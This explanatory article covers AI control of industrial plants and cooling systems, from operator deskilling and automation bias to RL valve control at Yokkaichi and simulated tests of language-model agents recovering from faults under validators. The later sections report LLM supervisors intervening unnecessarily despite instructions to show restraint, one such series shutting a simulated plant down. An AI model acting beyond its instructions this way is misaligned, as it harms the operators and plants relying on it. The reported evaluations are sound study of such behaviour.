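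Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Someone who regularly controls a tank by hand knows how quickly it responds and can correct the level with a few small adjustments. After months of watching an automatic controller do it, they may overcorrect, wait, and overcorrect again. Knowledge of how to diagnose faults also fades, because people remember best what they use often and get feedback on.

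The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring may have to build that picture during an emergency. The fault is probably unusual, so handling it takes more skill than ordinary manual control did.

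She also expected the problem to grow, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and their successors would not have. The same problem could arise at the Port Arthur refinery. Since January 2026, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, the refinery has been trying out software that gives guidance on alarms, based on past alarms and the responses that worked. Oil & Gas Journal describes the aim as giving early-career engineers the insight of veterans. This could help newcomers a great deal, but if they rarely work out answers themselves, the plant will eventually run short of veterans to learn from.

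An operator who receives advice still moves the valves, so Bainbridge's argument applies more to diagnosis than to hand skills. Evidence from aviation suggests that diagnostic skills deteriorate more easily. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

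*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the fall. Comparable measurements for process operators are hard to find.

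### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates instead of checking other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, they followed it in about 65% of cases, although they had other instruments they knew were reliable.

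Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop checking a system because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to supervise an automatic monitor while they did two other tasks. They detected about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had no other tasks missed few failures, so the problem comes partly from workload. Complacency may therefore be a particular risk for operators in an alarm flood, who have the least time to check advice.

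The flight simulation tested students, and trained operators may know their instruments better. The error has also appeared in process control. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process. The participants checked its diagnoses less than they should have, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong one.

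### Explanations, training and practice

Explanations are the most commonly proposed remedy for automation bias. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand tended to have better awareness. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Operators may gain more from evidence they can check, such as the two sensor readings that led to the diagnosis. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that would show the likely consequences of following the advice, but they have not yet tested one.

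The evidence for training is stronger. Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience failures of the aid during training, and those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. A plant could do the same by including unannounced wrong recommendations in its simulator training.

Adaptive support gives operators more or less help depending on how they are coping. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on records of the process, the alarms and the participants' actions on screen. In the flood scenario, it predicted with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail, often well in advance. They propose that the system could then ask the operator for permission to take over part of the recovery. They have not tested this with people in real time, and an operator who is already failing to cope would have one more request to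 answer.

Adaptive systems can also return tasks to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people back an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants detected more of the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge had similarly recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, with simulator practice where manual control would be unsafe. Operators who receive AI advice could also diagnose some faults with the suggestions switched off. This takes staff time, and the need for it grows as the AI improves, because operators with very reliable AI get the least practice in working without it.

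## What happened when AI ran real plants?

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators first spent six months reviewing an AI's valve settings and typing in the ones they accepted. In January 2022 engineers connected the AI directly to the valves, and it now controls them routinely. This is probably the longest published record of AI control in a chemical plant. Most of the other field evidence comes from data centres and large buildings, where AI controls the cooling.

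### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The plant produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business, now called ENEOS Materials, to the ENEOS group. A distillation column heats a mixture of hydrocarbons to separate out the butadiene. The separation is difficult because the hydrocarbons boil at similar temperatures. The column is heated partly by waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies, and partly by steam, which is expensive. If the liquid level in the column fluctuates, the quality of the butadiene can suffer.

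Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, published an interview, *"A world's first" is now routine*, in which plant staff said they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and advanced process control. A single PID loop holds one reading by moving one valve, whereas these two valves affected both the level and the energy bill. The companies have described the failed attempts only briefly, so an engineer who shares Skogestad's preference for simple linked loops could still ask whether a better conventional design would have worked.

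### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology introduced the AI's learning method in 2018. They called it factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, or FKDPP, and adapted it from a reinforcement-learning method for training robots.

Reinforcement learning can take millions of trials, as Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, points out. In Kanokogi's *Case Study AI-Based Autonomous Control*, he reports that FKDPP needed only about 30 to learn to run a simulated vinyl acetate plant with four valves and nine sensors. Each part of the method's name refers to something that reduces the number:

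- "Factorial" means that the program evaluates each valve separately. Four valves with ten positions each have 10,000 possible combinations but only 40 individual positions.
- "Kernel" refers to a way of measuring similarity. The program estimates how good a move is from similar situations it has already tried, so a trial with the level at 50% also provides information about 51%.
- "Dynamic policy programming" changes the policy gradually, so that a few lucky trials cannot overturn it.

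The gradual change follows a simple rule:

new probability of a move = old probability × exp(η × score) / Z

The score is the move's estimated long-run reward, η sets how large each change can be, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the program is equally likely to open or close a valve, opening scores 1, closing scores 0, and η is 0.5. After the update, it opens the valve 62% of the time, not 100%.

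In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Kanokogi also attributes the small number of trials to the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the method. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, considers reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' accounts of Yokkaichi do not give the reward they used, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gives to a steadier level relative to steam use.

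Before Yokkaichi, Yokogawa tried FKDPP on the air conditioning of its own semiconductor factory at Komagane. During a production outage in 2020, the program trained by trial and error on the real equipment for a day and learned to run it in about 20 rounds. Kanokogi reports that the factory then used 3.6% less liquefied petroleum gas. He chose that site partly because mistakes there posed little danger. Trial and error would have been too dangerous on the Yokkaichi column, which was full of flammable hydrocarbons, so the engineers trained that AI on a simulator.

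### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team first checked the trained AI against past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If engineers could not easily explain its behaviour, or were unsure it would save energy, the team trained it again.

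For the next six months, operators could see the settings the AI proposed for the real process, in real weather, and a person still reviewed each one before it was applied. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the AI.

When the team let the AI control the plant directly, they kept its outputs within rule-based limits and left the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. They also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could switch it off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The companies have not disclosed the values of the limits.

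The AI ran the two valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials reports that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification. The run ended because the plant was due for maintenance. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes that the companies had set 30 days as the minimum for success. An upset that happens once in several years would probably not have occurred in 35 days, so the run shows that the AI could handle ordinary conditions but gives little evidence about rare ones.

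Operators were nervous at first. A member of the production team told Yokogawa that several of them had phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. He explained that the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. In the same interview, a colleague said they had "no worries at all" before the trial because they could always return to normal operation. The phone calls suggest that some operators did not feel free to do this without permission, which would make it a weaker safeguard for the plant.

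### More than four years of use

The AI resumed work after the maintenance shutdown and ran for most of the following year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept the liquid level stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may have fallen by a smaller percentage. Yokogawa does not state the amount saved in tonnes.

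Product quality seems to have changed less. Hasegawa writes that the column had made good product under manual control, apart from occasional short upsets, and that quality during the 35 days matched average periods of normal operation. The main gains were therefore savings in steam and operators' time. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, but the plant's goal is 2%.

Yokogawa's accounts conflict on how well the AI worked after changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cited the AI's robustness, saying "the same AI control model" could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The later interview article describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Perhaps the old version would have worked and the team chose to improve it anyway. Until Yokogawa clarifies this, there is only weak evidence that the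 AI needs no retraining after a modification.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. In September 2026, Control Global reported that, according to Sakura, the AI had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored that article, and every figure from Yokkaichi comes from the supplier or its customer. But a rubber manufacturer probably wouldn't keep using a controller for four years if it regularly spoiled the product. A log of every time operators switched the AI off, and why, would be more informative than more performance figures.

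Other plants have been slow to follow. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa said that a project typically takes one to two years and that many customers hesitate, which he thinks is justified. He also described a trial at a Japanese brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240.

The largest known successor is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP agents control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervened manually far less often.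 These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Coordinating several agents is harder than the control problem at Yokkaichi, because one agent's correction can disturb the section that another agent controls.

### Borouge hands over faults

Borouge, a petrochemical company, has tried giving AI a more ambitious task than the routine adjustment AI took over at Yokkaichi. Ford writes that in a pilot with Honeywell at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, an agent found abnormal situations and corrected them in closed loop, with minimal oversight from operators. Of the decisions described at the start, this is closest to recovering from a fault.

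The trials took place on a working plant in 2025. In January 2026, Borouge announced that the trials had shown the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15% (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). The announcement does not define "efficiency" or state how long the trials lasted or what the companies compared them with. "Potential" suggests a projection, and downtime is hard to measure in a short trial. A unit that normally stops five times a year would stop once or twice in four months on average, so four months without a stop would not show that downtime had fallen by a fifth.

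Honeywell (2026) launched a product based on this work, Experion Cognition, in June and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The software makes recommendations to operators and also takes some actions itself. Honeywell reports that in several pilots it predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, somewhat less than the 12 minutes at Port Arthur. Timely prediction is only part of a recovery, and Honeywell's and Borouge's announcements do not specify which faults the agent encountered, what equipment it could move, how many of its corrections worked or how often an operator had to step in.

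Jim Masso, who heads Honeywell's process automation business, said the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge was more cautious in the same announcement, saying it planned to demonstrate the technology further and look into using it more widely.

Honeywell also expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants with a veteran's knowledge. This could save a company a lot of money as its older operators retire. But Bainbridge's argument applies too, because the operator who took over after a failed correction would be watching more equipment and have less experience with it.

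### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling has much in common with process control. Pumps, fans and valves keep temperatures within limits, and conventional controllers normally run them. Owners can measure the benefit of AI control on an electricity meter, which may be why the evidence is better for cooling than for chemical plants.

In 2016, Google began using an AI to recommend actions to its data-centre operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations but found them too much effort to carry out. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, and Google then let the AI act directly. Every five minutes, the AI collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and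 discards any action that it rates as low-confidence or that would break a safety limit. The local control system checks the chosen action again before carrying it out, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

The savings more than doubled in the first nine months, but Google measured them against past performance, so other changes in the data centres may have contributed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised an earlier figure of a 40% saving from the advisory system because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. There is also some doubt about whether Google used reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count the data centres as an example without a public primary source that establishes it.

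*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested a similar AI for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. Trane had also tuned its own controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

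This AI chose 12 settings every five minutes from about 100,000 candidates. A group of neural networks predicted what each candidate would do, and the AI kept a candidate only if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average predicted value of a reading, such as the water temperature, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets how cautious the AI is, and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 7°C, the networks predict 6.8°C on average, σ is 0.2 and α is 2. The result is 7.2°C, so the AI rejects the candidate even though the average prediction is within the limit. The AI usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement between the networks, and occasionally tried a less certain one to learn from it.

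Luo and colleagues report several problems. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list them all in advance. The team wrote 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and some combinations left the AI with no permitted action. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The historical data came from a controller that rarely varied its settings, so the networks often learned to ignore the effect of the settings they were supposed to choose. The AI and the existing controller both sometimes broke the limits on conditions, at similar rates. The AI saved least in hot weather with high demand, when most equipment had to run near full capacity whatever the AI decided.

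Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI entirely on past records from a commercial data centre in China, with no simulator. It controlled the fans and cold-water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The data centre's operator let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room at first, then 6, then all 11. In over 2,000 hours during 2024, the researchers saw no temperature violations.

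Most of the saving came from slower fans. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so one that turns 10% more slowly uses about 27% less power. To compensate, the AI opened the water valves slightly more. Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by the units in the server room but not by the chillers that supply the cold water, so the chillers may have used more energy and offset some of the saving. Their highest figures also compare the AI in autumn with the old controllers in May. In a small test room with a stricter temperature limit, two other reinforcement-learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, so the good record at the data centre does not extend to reinforcement learning as a whole.

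Meta has used AI to set the airflow in some of its data centres since 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that temperatures stayed within specification in the pilot and that the company was extending the method to other existing sites. FLUIX AI (2026) let its software control the cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months within limits that the operators set. The company reports no breaches of the service conditions, but it calculated the energy saving with a model.

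| Site | What the AI controlled | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Cooling plant | Past performance | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| University campus (Luo and colleagues) | 12 settings of the chilled-water plant | Tuned conventional controller, on alternate days | 9% of the plant's energy |
| Mixed-use building (Luo and colleagues) | 12 settings of the chilled-water plant | Tuned conventional controller, on alternate days | 13% of the plant's energy |
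| Data centre in China (Zhan and colleagues) | Fans and water valves | PID control at similar server loads | 14% to 21% of the cooling units' energy, relative to the servers' |
| One region of data centres (Meta) | Airflow setpoint | Previous control | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |
| Data centre in Knoxville (FLUIX AI) | Site's cooling | Model | 0.4 megawatt-hours a day |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems in the table. The alternate-day tests deserve the most weight, and they showed smaller savings than Google's comparison with its own past performance. Companies also have little reason to announce a trial that failed. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. It also reports that some systems have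 performed worse in the field as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions make simulated savings look too high.

### What the successful cases share

The best-documented systems all have narrow tasks. The AI at Yokkaichi sets two valves, and Meta's sets the airflow. Their engineers could define a good result in advance, usually less energy use within fixed limits, and compare it with months of earlier data. A good result is much harder to define for an agent that recovers from faults, because the best response may be to sacrifice production or stop the plant. Borouge's pilot is the only one of these cases in which an agent reportedly did this work, and it has the least published evidence.

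The processes are also slow. A column that needs an adjustment every 15 minutes, or a building that needs one every five, gives people and fixed programs some time to notice a bad setting. Cooling for the newest AI chips may leave less time. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes an agent that changes the setpoints of liquid-cooling units as soon as the chips draw more power, before the coolant warms up. Phaidra, which sells the agent, says this cuts the response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds. At that speed nobody can review individual commands, so protection against a bad setting depends on the limits placed on the agent.

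Such limits already matter in the slower cases. The interlocks at Yokkaichi and the local checks in Google's data centres do not depend on the AI, so they can still act when it is wrong. They also make the AI's safety record harder to interpret, because the plant would have run safely even if a limit had blocked a dangerous command every week. The accounts of both sites leave out how often the limits blocked such commands.

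All the well-documented systems can return to conventional control, but what that involves differs by site. In the Trane buildings, the old program takes over automatically when the AI finds no safe action, and can run the cooling indefinitely. At Yokkaichi, conventional control of those two valves meant an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes. Experienced staff could still do that in 2022 because they had only just stopped doing it, but an operator hired since then may never have done it for a full shift.

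## Can language-model agents recover a plant from faults nobody programmed for?

A language model has more to add in recovering from faults than in any other decision an agent might take over. Engineers can program a fixed response to any fault they foresee, but operators have to deal with the rest, and may meet a particular fault only once in a career. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, point out that operators in this position lack experience, have little time and often face an alarm flood. The knowledge they need may be spread over equipment diagrams, interlock lists and written procedures. A language model can draw on these to propose a remedy that nobody wrote in advance.

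Apart from Borouge's pilot, which has little documentation, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. A laboratory at Imperial College London that ABB helps to fund ran many of them.

### Propose, check and try again

The Imperial group treats the model's answer as a proposal that something else has to check. Its agent works in a loop:

1. **Monitor.** Software compares the plant's readings with their normal ranges and detects a fault.
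2. **Propose.** The language model receives a description of the situation and suggests an action.
3. **Simulate.** A digital twin, a running computer model of the plant, tries the action.
4. **Validate.** A validator compares the result with the plant's limits.
5. **Reprompt.** If the action fails, the model receives the reason and proposes another.
6. **Fall back.** After a set number of failures, a cautious fixed policy or a person takes over.

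Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the middle of the loop as three formulas:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

a ~ π(· | p)

z = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, f is the detected fault, h is the record of earlier rejections, and K is a database of knowledge about the plant, from which R retrieves the relevant parts. Φ assembles all of this into a prompt, p, and the language model, π, produces an action, a. The symbol ~ means the action is sampled at random, so the same prompt can lead to different proposals. The validator, V, uses the database and a model of the plant, M, to produce a verdict, z, and only an accepted action reaches the equipment.

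Suppose the pump on the tank fails while the inlet is open. Engineers have described the recovery as a state machine, which lists the conditions the tank can be in and the permitted moves between them:

| State | Condition | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pump failed, inlet open | 1 |
| 1 | Pump failed, inlet closed | 2 |
| 2 | Standby pump running, inlet closed | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | Normal running | 0 |

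The agent has to get from state 0 to state 3. At first h is empty, and the model proposes 0 → 2 → 3, which would start the standby pump without first closing the inlet. The validator looks up state 0, finds that only state 1 may follow, and rejects the plan. The reason, "no move from 0 to 2", is added to h and so to the next prompt. The model now proposes 0 → 1 → 2 → 3. Every move is in the table, so the validator accepts the plan, and the agent closes the inlet, starts the standby pump and reopens the inlet.

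### State machines and heaters

In July 2025 Vyas and Mercangöz tested the loop on random state machines with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 permitted moves. Their abstract lists 180 machines, but the results cover ten sizes with 20 machines each, for a total of 200. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, found a valid path in every case within five reprompts.

Averaged over the ten sizes, GPT-4o's first proposal was valid 93% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 84%. Reprompting raised both to 100%, but Llama 3.2, a small open model, improved only from 53% to 61%. Models often proposed a path they had already tried, despite instructions in the prompt to avoid doing so.

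The task was easier than one would expect from the size of the machines, because the shortest route averaged fewer than three steps in both GPT models' tests. The experiment shows that the models can follow a map and usually learn from a correction. But a plant with such a map would not need a language model to read it, because a standard search algorithm would find the shortest path every time, almost instantly.

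The second experiment used a real laboratory rig with two small heaters. The controller had to hold their average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulation of the rig, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID's, which is generous for the simulation, where the model's error was about three times PID's.

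They also write that removing the reprompting step revealed its "critical role", but they give no figures for the heaters without it. Many of GPT-3.5's first answers on the rig were unusable. It needed 39 reprompts because its settings would not bring the temperature closer to the target and 20 because it set the heater power outside the permitted range.

### A mixing unit and a reactor

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, moved on to simulations that look more like a plant. The first is a mixing unit in which a main pump empties three tanks into a fourth, with a bypass pump as an alternative. The agent chooses the next state and switches valves and pumps on or off. The second is a stirred-tank reactor under PID control, where the agent can change the setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. Each model faced each fault ten times:

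| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successes (mean time per run) | GPT-4o-mini: successes (mean time per run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 (36 s) | 10 (39 s) |
| Mixing unit: worn pump | 10 (34 s) | 5 (33 s) |
| Mixing unit: clogged line | 10 (34 s) | 10 (51 s) |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 (31 s) | 6 (42 s) |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 (32 s) | 10 (45 s) |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 (51 s) | 9 (43 s) |
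| Reactor: worn pump | 10 (51 s) | 10 (37 s) |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 (54 s) | 4 (51 s) |

As deposits build up in the fouled reactor, heat escapes more slowly, so the PID loop opens the cooling valve further. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature keeps rising, and lowering the temperature setpoint would not help. In the successful runs, the agent instead reduced the inlet flow so that the reaction produced less heat, which kept the plant running at a lower output.

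When the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini's first proposal failed in six runs, and reprompting rescued none of them. Rejecting a proposal can correct a slip, but does little if the model has misunderstood the fault. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run with the same fault, though it usually needed about two reprompts. Both are small models, well behind the best of late 2026.

### What the two kinds of validation miss

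A symbolic validator uses a written description of the plant to check whether a valve in the proposal exists, whether a setpoint is within its range and whether the next state is permitted. These checks are almost instant, so the agent can make many attempts, but they don't test how the plant will behave over time.

The recovery plan for the tank could fail for this reason. If the level is 60% when the standby pump starts, and the pump lowers it by 5 percentage points a minute while the inlet is closed, the level will reach 10% after 10 minutes and the interlock will stop the pump. A plan that reopens the inlet after 12 minutes uses only permitted moves, so the symbolic validator accepts it. A simulation-based validator would run the plan on a digital twin and reject it because the level reaches 10% before the inlet reopens.

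Simulation takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend giving a specific reason for each rejection. "The level reaches 10% two minutes before the inlet opens" is more useful to the model than "unsafe".

A digital twin can only predict what its builders have modelled, so, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot test a remedy for a truly new fault. Even an accurate twin can miss problems that develop after the period it simulates. Alhazmi's validator simulates each action for six hours, with exact knowledge of the plant's state and of the disturbance affecting it. Three of his 156 test runs still ended in an automatic shutdown, although the validator had accepted every action that led to it. Each action looked harmless over six hours, but together they overfilled or drained a vessel 10 to 22 hours into the run.

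### Twenty scenarios on the acetone plant

The simulated acetone plant from the first section provides the broadest comparison of validators. Vyas and Mercangöz gave it 20 scenarios, half with a single fault and half with two or three. With no agent and no operator, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows the number of stops when an agent could act:

| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano, deciding up to every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | Llama 3.2, deciding only at new events | Time per decision, GPT-5 nano at new events |
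|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format and range only | 9 | 7 | 13 | 8 s |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 | 20 s |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 12 | 118 s |
| Rules on evidence and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 | 28 s |
| The same rules and a digital twin | 6 | 7 | 9 | 99 s |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Validation helped GPT-5 nano more when it could intervene often. A second opinion from the same model was the least reliable check, perhaps because the model tends to make the same mistakes in both calls. The rules helped Llama most. They required it to cite real readings and follow a written procedure. These requirements may have guided Llama to a usable action as much as they blocked bad ones.

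Some unchecked actions made matters worse. When a drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. Otherwise, the right decision was to stop the plant in a controlled way rather than keep trying to save production.

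### Newer models against simple rules

Alhazmi tested more recent models, Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. He switched off some of its advanced control loops, as often happens in real plants, and ran 13 scenarios three times each. Without a supervisor, 15 of the 39 runs ended in a shutdown. With Sonnet-5 as supervisor, none did when the model was set to reason at length and one did when it was set to reason briefly. There were no shutdowns with DeepSeek and two with GLM.

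The agents look very good at avoiding shutdowns, but so do the alternatives. The plant had no shutdowns under its full conventional control, or under a script of nine general rules for responding to alarms, which Alhazmi wrote without tailoring it to the scenarios. The plant also made more product under full conventional control than under any of the models. The models could switch the advanced loops back on, so part of their success came from existing engineering.

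The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the disturbance would have corrected itself, although they had instructions to show restraint and a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. The script intervened in 4 of its 15 such runs. Most of the models' unnecessary actions did no serious harm, but a series of five by GLM emptied a vessel and shut down the plant.

The models' advantage was in diagnosis. Sonnet-5, reasoning at length, finished with the correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with 3 for the script. But Sonnet-5's first diagnosis was correct in only 10 runs, and it sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis later. An operator could benefit from a good diagnosis without giving the model any control.

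Rosenthal's distillation results are also mixed. His DeepSeek agent reached some unusual purity targets with much less accumulated error than a tuned model predictive controller. Alhazmi notes that the same agent did worse at countering disturbances, which resemble faults more than target changes do.

Tests on real equipment are still rare. At the University of Stuttgart, Xia built prototypes in which language models planned tasks and controlled automation systems. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) reports that a high share of the models' commands were correct, but that the method depends on precise digital models and still needs people in safety-critical conditions. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) has so far covered only heating in a single zone. Of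 the fault-recovery experiments described above, only the two-heater experiment used physical equipment, and its model was GPT-3.5.

### Mistakes the models made

The Imperial group's tutorial warns that language models may name components that do not exist. Its experiments and Alhazmi's document several other errors:

- GPT-3.5 repeatedly asked for more or less heater power than the rig allowed, although the prompt stated the limits.
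- One model gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. Another calculation ignored heat loss. Over 30 seconds, the model's predicted temperature drifted 3.3 degrees above the correct value, on a heater that was warming by only about half a degree.
- In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never forgot a valve or pump it needed, but it sometimes switched on the worn main pump as well as the bypass. With a faulty sensor, it took the bypass when the normal route still worked.
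- GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was draining, even when the prompt included the drum's level and how the control loops worked.
- GLM-5.2 correctly identified a change in the feed's composition, then switched to a loss of feed that had not happened. The setpoint changes that followed shut the plant down.

Fixed checks can catch an invented valve or an impossible power setting. The later errors in the list are harder to catch because each command was valid on its own.

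### How new were the faults?

These experiments tested only faults that someone had anticipated, although the complete responses were not programmed in advance. In the mixing unit and the reactor, the monitoring software identified the fault for the agent. On the acetone plant, the diagnosis step selected the fault from a catalogue, and the knowledge database already linked faults to symptoms and possible actions. Alhazmi's models selected from a list of 12 diagnoses.

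The combined faults on the acetone plant come closest to faults nobody programmed for, because engineers rarely write a procedure for every pair of failures. Most versions of the agent failed to prevent a stop in five of those ten scenarios, though some of the five may have had no solution.

Preparing the agent also takes a lot of work. The database for the simulated acetone plant has 680 entries and 1,157 links between them, and a real plant would need far more. Vyas and colleagues consider building it the part of deploying such an agent that takes the most work, and they want people to review any safety-critical information that software extracts from engineering documents. With an agent, engineers may not have to write a rule for every fault, but they still have to describe the plant accurately enough for the agent to work out a response.

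### Is a language model fast enough?

A single call to one of the cloud models in the mixing and reactor tests took two to four seconds, but retries, database searches and simulation made the whole process much longer. On the heater rig, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the readings in the prompt went out of date, which caused more rejections and more delay. In the simulated version, which paused while the model worked, the average was 12 seconds.

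The acetone plant also paused, but its published times show where delay would have mattered. After the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped in just under seven minutes. GPT-5 nano with a digital twin needed about two minutes per decision, which leaves some margin after the fault is detected. Mistral 7B, running on a local computer with the same digital twin, needed 6 minutes 45 seconds, almost all of the available time.

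A company may still prefer a local model, because a cloud model sends information about its process to another firm and stops working if the connection fails. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. For slow processes such as Alhazmi's, where trouble develops over hours, even a delay of several minutes would be acceptable.

### When it is the wrong tool

According to the tutorial, engineers should use something else when existing rules already cover the problem, the plant needs a response within milliseconds, or there are so few possible faults that fixed logic can handle them all.

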